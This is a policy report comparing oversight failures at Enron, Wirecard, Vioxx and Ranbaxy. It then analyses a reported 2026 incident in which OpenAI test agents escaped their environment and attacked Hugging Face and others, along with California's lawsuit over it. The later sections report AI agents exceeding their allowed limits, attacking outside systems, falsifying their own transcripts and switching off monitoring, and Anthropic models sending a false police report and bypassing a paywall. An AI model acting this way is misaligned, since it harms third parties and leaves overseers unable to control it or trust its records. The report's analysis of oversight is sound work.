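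Most of the lawsuits came after the withdrawal, so they mainly compensated patients and revealed what Merck had known. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 of them. The lawsuits also gave researchers access to Merck's files, which Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used in a 2008 *JAMA* article about two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 assigned to a placebo. That July, Merck sent the FDA an analysis that used a different method and showed 29 deaths in the Vioxx group and 17 in the placebo group, which made the drug look less dangerous. Psaty and Kronmal had advised plaintiffs' lawyers, and Merck rejected their criticism.

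In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order new trials and label changes for drugs already on sale. It also required companies to publish the results of many of their trials, and told the FDA to build a system for finding side effects in large sets of medical records. That system made studies like Graham's a routine part of the FDA's work.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was an Indian company that sold generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines. Instead of repeating the original clinical trials, a generic manufacturer has to show that its copy works in the body in much the same way as the original and that the drug will last until its expiry date. The FDA reviewed Ranbaxy's test results and inspected its factories, but it did not discover that the company had made up some of its data. Inspectors usually announced visits to foreign factories in advance and relied heavily on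 the companies' records.

In 2004, Ranbaxy's head of research asked Dinesh Thakur, a director at the company, to check the data behind its drugs. Thakur found widespread fabrication. In a statement in the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), he said the company knew about the problems but failed to correct them. He resigned and contacted the FDA in 2005.

In 2008, the FDA banned about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs after finding problems at factories in India. The next year, it accused the company of falsifying data and stopped reviewing applications for drugs from one of the factories, Business Standard reports. Thakur's lawyer credits him with supplying the information that led to these actions. The lawyer has an interest in saying so, but the government also gave Thakur a large reward for supplying information.

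Thakur also sued Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act, the law David Franklin had used over Neurontin. The case stayed secret until Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013. These included selling substandard drugs with intent to defraud and lying to the government, according to Eban's *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (2013). Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle the civil claims, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Thakur received about $48.6 million.

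Thakur's tip worked, but slowly. The FDA took about three years to ban the drugs, and the guilty plea came almost eight years after the tip. The civil settlement covered drugs that Ranbaxy sold as late as September 2010. In 2011, the FDA even approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which the company made at a different factory, in New Jersey.

A 2012 court-approved agreement with the FDA also required Ranbaxy to bring in outside experts to check its factories and data. Citeline's *Ranbaxy’s $500 Million Settlement Includes Criminal Penalties* explains that the agreement still bound the company after the guilty plea. A tip had therefore led to government enforcement, which led to audits. Also in 2012, Congress made generic manufacturers pay fees that helped to fund more inspections abroad, and it barred drugs from factories that refused or delayed an inspection.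 Deaths linked to contaminated heparin from China, a blood thinner, probably contributed at least as much as Ranbaxy to these changes.

### When the layers failed together

In each case, several overseers relied on the same source:

| Case | What the overseers relied on | What gave them new information | Time from early warning to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Andersen's approval | Andersen's change of mind and press reports | Almost 3 years, to bankruptcy |
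| Wirecard | Documents from the company and its partners | Direct answers from the banks | About 5 years, to insolvency |
| Vioxx | Merck's trials and its explanation of the heart attacks | A trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo | About 4 years, to withdrawal |
| Ranbaxy | The company's own test data | Thakur's evidence, followed by inspections | About 3 years to the ban and 8 to the guilty plea |

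Enron's directors and the SEC both relied on Andersen, so three layers of oversight did little more than one would have done. Germany's panel made a similar mistake when it stopped its work to wait for KPMG. In Ranbaxy's case, the FDA did examine the evidence itself. But much of that evidence came from the company, so more inspectors reading the same records might have missed the fabrication too.

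New information helped only when it reached someone able and willing to use it. Watkins, Graham and the 2016 whistleblower all gave insiders or officials good reasons to investigate, with little immediate effect. Watkins's warning went to people with conflicts of interest, and Graham's managers had their own decision to defend. The German panel had no power to make a bank answer its questions. Thakur's tip was the most successful, and it went to an agency that could inspect factories and ban drugs.

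The Ranbaxy case is the best evidence here that whistleblowing and inspections can work better together than alone. FDA inspectors had missed the fabrication before Thakur's tip, and the tip alone could not have removed any drugs from sale. But this is only one company, and the FDA might have discovered the fraud later without Thakur.

### What four scandals cannot show

These cases are famous because oversight failed, so we can learn little from them about how often it works. Like the surveys of how frauds came to light, they leave out the frauds that oversight prevented. Someone who studied four frauds that auditors and regulators didn't stop would find that oversight had failed, whether it stops 95 of every 100 planned frauds or only 20. Dyck and colleagues studied all of Andersen's large clients, not only those involved in scandals.

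The same problem applies to the whistleblowers and journalists in these cases. They turned out to be right, but few people write histories of critics who wrongly accused an honest company. BaFin was wrong to treat Wirecard's critics mainly as suspects, but that doesn't mean regulators should always believe critics. Regulators should check the disputed facts, for example by asking the bank whether it holds the money.

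Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Enron's footnote about its deals with Fastow's partnership now seems like an obvious clue, but SEC staff told the Senate investigators that the SEC's usual screening would not have selected that year's report for review. ESMA's reviewers acknowledged this risk and tried to judge BaFin and the panel by what those bodies could have known at the time.

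The comparisons within each case are more convincing than the overall pattern. EY accepted Wirecard's cash balances for years until the banks replied. Inspectors found much more at Ranbaxy after Thakur told them where to look. In both cases, the company and the overseer stayed the same while the information changed, so it is reasonable to think the information made the difference. These comparisons do not show how often a tip or a special audit would help at other companies.

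### What finance and drugs have that AI lacks

Enron's auditor, Andersen, had settled accounting rules to apply. When Andersen decided that the accounting for the Raptors was wrong, Enron had to correct its accounts by a specific amount. An AI auditor has no comparable rule for deciding whether a model is safe enough. But companies can exploit precise rules. A company that owned more than half of another generally had to include the other's debts in its own accounts, and Enron owned half or slightly less of many of its affiliates. AI developers could exploit a precise safety threshold in the same way.

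Financial auditors can also check a company's claims with its bank. The closest equivalent for AI might be a cloud provider's record of how much computing power a developer has used, which could reveal an undisclosed training run. But the record would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous, and developers that own their data centres would hold the records themselves.

Drug companies can test for harm by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo. Researchers could study some harms from AI the same way, for example by testing whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier. Trials of rare harms need far more people. If a chatbot doubled the yearly risk of some serious harm from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, researchers would have to follow more than two million people in each group for a year to see about as many cases as in the final Vioxx trial. The most popular chatbots have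 enough users for that, but no trial could measure the risk of a catastrophe that might happen only once.

Drug companies also need the FDA's approval to sell a drug, whereas American AI developers can release a model without a licence. Even with a licensing authority, the Vioxx and Ranbaxy cases took years to resolve. The drugs involved stayed much the same throughout, but an AI developer might replace its model several times before an investigation of the first version ended.

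## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI less than four months later, so this case has moved much faster than the ones over Vioxx and Ranbaxy. Incident reporting, whistleblowing, liability and audits have all played some part. But no court has ruled on the state's claims, and much of the detail comes from the complaint, which gives only the state's side.

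### From the attack to the lawsuits

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The complaint cites OpenAI's own account that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks.

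OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. In early August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

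OpenAI published a fuller report on 26 August, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and said the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers.

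OpenAI's agents had carried out similar attacks before. In May, they had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, and in June they had breached an Australian government health portal. LawAI notes that both incidents became known only later.

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a process for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the company's instructions or goals. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers six cases the company disclosed around that time. A week later, news organisations reported the Australian breach and attempts on other targets, including a university's digital library.

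OpenAI announced on 25 September that it would pause training of its most capable models, and the pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's account of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). On 30 September, California served the subpoena announced in its Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

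Two lawsuits followed in November. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a court to order changes at all five companies. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone on 16 November.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. It is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report of 4 December. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

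### Which incidents OpenAI had to report

California learned of the Hugging Face attack outside its own incident-reporting law, SB 53. State officials later said that the attack fell below the law's threshold, which mostly requires death, injury or very large losses. The law may have had a second gap. It covers only incidents that involve a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack met that definition. If it did not, OpenAI would not have had to report an incident involving that model alone, even if somebody had died.

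In Europe, OpenAI may have had to report the incident only because one of the models involved was publicly available. It is uncertain how far the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model to the public on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger for a report. Once Sol's involvement triggered the duty to report, the report also had to cover the internal model. If the same attack had involved only internal models, the AI Office might have learned of it only from the news.

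According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. Neither omission is clearly unlawful, because the Act's definition of a serious incident fits cyberattacks badly.

A report in May might have prevented the attack in July, because a regulator that knew about RubyGems could have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents, and the company might have tightened its controls. But someone would first have had to recognise that the incident showed a wider problem, and the Commission had no power to enforce these duties until 2 August. If OpenAI did not know in May what its agents were doing, a duty to report would have achieved nothing unless the company also had a duty to monitor them.

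OpenAI's new process does not depend on these legal definitions. The company has said it is willing to share information voluntarily and has called for common global standards for incident reporting. Voluntary sharing could reveal the many incidents that no law covers. But OpenAI decides what qualifies and can change its mind, and, as LawAI notes, other developers may be less willing to share.

### What people outside the company could see

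Hugging Face, which had its own records, gave the first warning. It could see that somebody was inside its systems without OpenAI's cooperation. Similarly, in the hypothetical case of the coding agent, the server logs of the firms the agent entered were among the few sources that could show what the developer had missed or left out.

Victims can provide this check only when an agent attacks someone other than its developer. The California Attorney General also alleges that groups of OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. No outside firm would have logs of those attacks, so the public would have to rely on the company, its staff or an auditor with unusually deep access.

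Even the company's own records may be unreliable. According to LawAI, some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified the transcripts of their own activity. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Honest managers could therefore pass on false information, whereas the usual worry has been that managers themselves might hide or alter evidence. An incident report, an audit and a lawsuit that all relied on the falsified transcripts would share the same errors.

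Other developers may have a similar weakness. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or rely on written instructions to restrain them. An auditor could have turned this general testimony into a specific warning about OpenAI by testing whether its monitoring would notice an escape.

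After the attack, OpenAI commissioned and published an independent report, according to the company's statement in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Such a report can explain what went wrong, and publishing it lets other developers learn from it, which California's confidential reports do not. But an investigation after the harm serves a different purpose from an audit before it, and OpenAI chose its own investigator.

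*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, on the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. Evaluators who watch the tests could notice an escape that a review of documents would miss. But if "before release" covers only models that OpenAI plans to sell, the arrangement would have left out the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It would then resemble the chatbot audit in the hypothetical case, which was accurate but covered the wrong system.

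### What insiders added

Insiders' statements carry much less weight in the California Attorney General's complaint than Frances Haugen's documents did in the cases against Meta. The complaint quotes a statement by current and former OpenAI employees, who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They were warning about what may happen if AI capabilities advance very quickly. They did not say in that passage that OpenAI's test environment was insecure in July, or that any manager knew it was.

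The quotation helps the state in a more limited way. It shows that people who know the technology well consider loss of control a serious danger, which makes the lawsuit harder to dismiss as alarmism. It also supports the state's request for a court order, because a judge is more likely to intervene early if the next incident could be much worse. But to prove that OpenAI ignored warning signs, the state would need evidence more like a dated message from an engineer to a manager.

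OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after the attack, and David Robinson resigned. The dismissals would be retaliation if the researchers lost their jobs for raising safety concerns. The order of events can't establish that, and neither can the researchers' reply to the company, since employers and the people they dismiss often disagree about the reason. A court or labour agency could examine the company's messages and compare how it treated other staff.

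Whether California law protects someone in this position depends on what they reported and to whom. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the authorities that a large developer has broken its published framework. An employee who reports a danger that involves no violation is protected only by SB 53 itself, which covers only certain risk staff. A safety researcher is more likely than most engineers to be covered, but the protection does not extend to everything an employee might say in public.

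Whatever their reason, dismissals can also discourage the colleagues who remain. But former employees may become useful witnesses. A confidentiality agreement does not usually excuse them from a subpoena, so the state could question them under oath about what they saw. A lawsuit can therefore obtain information from people who would never have volunteered it.

### What compulsion added

At first, officials mostly made requests, which do not oblige a company to hand over anything. The coalition of 15 states demanded openness in August, and House Democrats sent a letter. California later issued a subpoena, which was legally binding.

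OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the complaint alleges, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. If both counts measure the same thing, the public had heard of about a third of them.

The figures may not measure the same thing. An agent that ignores an instruction and one that attacks another company could both count as a loss of control, so readers can't tell from the total how many of the 80 incidents were serious. OpenAI may also have found some incidents only when it searched old records after July, and it may still have been investigating them. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tests the company ran. The gap is good evidence that public disclosure was incomplete, but readers can infer little from it about how dangerous the undisclosed incidents were.

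It is also unclear how much the subpoena contributed to the disclosure. The complaint says OpenAI "recently admitted" the figure to the Attorney General's office, which could refer to a formal response or a conversation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The threat of compulsion probably helped, though this is an inference from the fact that a company has more reason to talk to an official who can sue it.

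The state says that it got little else. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to "substantially comply". If the state is right, the subpoena produced a total but not the records that would explain it. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get those records, because in discovery a judge can order OpenAI to produce its incident log and penalise it for refusing.

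The subpoena partly made up for the weakness of California's reporting law. If SB 53 had required a report on each escape, the state would already have had much of the information it was demanding, and the subpoena would have added less. But the state knew there was something to investigate because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and OpenAI had announced it. Without any disclosure, Bonta might never have issued a subpoena. Reporting and subpoenas can therefore be complements when officials know nothing, but substitutes once officials know enough to start asking questions.

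### How the complaint uses OpenAI's own statements

The state's two main claims are that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that many people share. The front page of the complaint cites the statutes for these claims but not SB 53, so the case may never test the penalties that SB 53 created for frontier developers.

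The first claim centers on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The complaint calls these assurances misleading in light of the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Because OpenAI had published the framework, the state could compare a specific promise with what the company did.

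The state also quotes disclosures that OpenAI made after the attack. Boone reports that Bonta cites the October report on disabled monitoring and a research report, about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers who advise companies to write less down could point to this complaint as an example, because OpenAI published findings that other developers need and the state used them in a lawsuit against it.

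But the state also attacks OpenAI for what it did not publish, so the complaint suggests that both publishing and withholding information carry risks. Other developers will have a reason to disclose more if the court penalises OpenAI mainly for misleading assurances and undisclosed incidents, but a reason to publish less if the October and November reports hurt OpenAI most.

The later reports are weaker evidence than they first appear because they cannot show what OpenAI knew in July. A company that discovers in October that its agents can switch off monitoring may have been careless not to find out earlier, but it did not necessarily lie in June. The state would have a stronger case if it could prove its allegation that signs of escape were visible in the weeks before the attack.

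The state has yet to prove several other things. It makes its allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that it thinks are true but has not yet established. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but that is easier to say in hindsight. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, but a serious failure can also happen at a company that takes safety seriously. Even if OpenAI broke its own monitoring policy, the state has not yet shown that better monitoring would have stopped the attack.

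The size of any penalty is just as uncertain. The state wants $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it instead counted each of 100,000 people who had seen a misleading statement, the total would be $500 million. The state has also asked for restitution, for any profits from the alleged violations, and for orders that would change how OpenAI operates. A detailed order about testing could affect safety more than either sum.

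### OpenAI's defence and Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He listed what OpenAI had done since July, including its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and the new reporting framework. The company also said, in the statement Smalley quotes, that it had notified the affected organisations.

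The claim that other companies have the same problem is well supported. Anthropic has said that its Claude model reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. It later disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications through a live government website. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites news reports of two more incidents, in which Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The nonprofits also allege that several companies have investigated hundreds and then thousands of such events.

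The fact that OpenAI's rivals had similar accidents is weaker as a legal defence. A court can find a whole industry careless under Judge Hand's ruling on the tugs without radios, and a claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told the public. OpenAI could still argue that no developer yet knows how to contain these models reliably, which would matter to whether its precautions were reasonable. The state would probably answer that a company that cannot contain a model should not test it with so little supervision.

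The complaint about being singled out is more persuasive as an argument about incentives. If a state sues the developer whose failures are best known, a rival that has searched less thoroughly for its own failures, or published less about them, may avoid a suit. The nonprofits' suit and the Commission's inquiries reduce this problem because they cover more than one company.

The public record does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is safer. Anthropic has fewer known incidents than the 80 that OpenAI allegedly admitted, but OpenAI's total came from a state attorney general's investigation, while Anthropic's came from its own announcements and news reports. It would be fairer to compare Anthropic's total with the number of incidents OpenAI had made public before investigators asked. Even that comparison would be rough, because each company decides how hard to look for incidents and what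 to count as one.

The Commission may be able to compare them more evenly, since it asked both companies about their breaches and whether these had affected organisations in the EU. But it first faces a dispute over its powers. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers attacks that happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

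### Which links between the levers the case supports

Some of the connections between the levers are visible in public documents. Others rest mainly on timing:

| Possible link | What happened | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's warning led to a company disclosure | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which later announced the attack | Strong, since OpenAI says it had not known |
| Company disclosures supported a lawsuit | The complaint cites OpenAI's safety promises and later reports | Strong, though the court may give them little weight |
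| Insiders supported a lawsuit | The complaint quotes an employees' statement | Strong that the state used it, weak that it made a difference |
| A subpoena produced a fuller count | OpenAI gave officials a much higher figure than it had published | Moderate, because it may have volunteered the figure |
| A report to the EU led to an inquiry | The AI Office had OpenAI's report and later asked for more | Weak, because the attack was already public |
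| A lawsuit led to outside evaluation | OpenAI announced four evaluators on the day the state sued | Weak, since the company must have planned this earlier |
| Fear of lawsuits reduced reporting | Most of the alleged incidents were not public | Weak, because there are other explanations for the gap |

None of these rows shows that two levers are complements in the strict sense. Showing this would require some idea of what the subpoena would have achieved without public disclosure, or what disclosure would have achieved without the threat of a subpoena, and one company's case can't provide both sides of either comparison. The case became prominent because the agents attacked a well-known firm that noticed, so we can learn little from it about incidents in which the victim is less alert or no outsider is involved.

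It is also too early to tell whether OpenAI's response is cosmetic. A six-day pause in training could have fixed a specific fault, or it could have changed nothing. An independent count of escapes before and after the new safeguards, using the same definition, would be better evidence of whether the rate has fallen.

OpenAI's internal incident log might show when staff first learned of the May and June incidents, how serious each of the 80 was, and whether anyone had warned about the test environment before July. If the case reaches discovery, the state can demand the log. If OpenAI settles first, as Meta did with most of the states that sued it, the log may stay private unless the settlement requires the company to release it.
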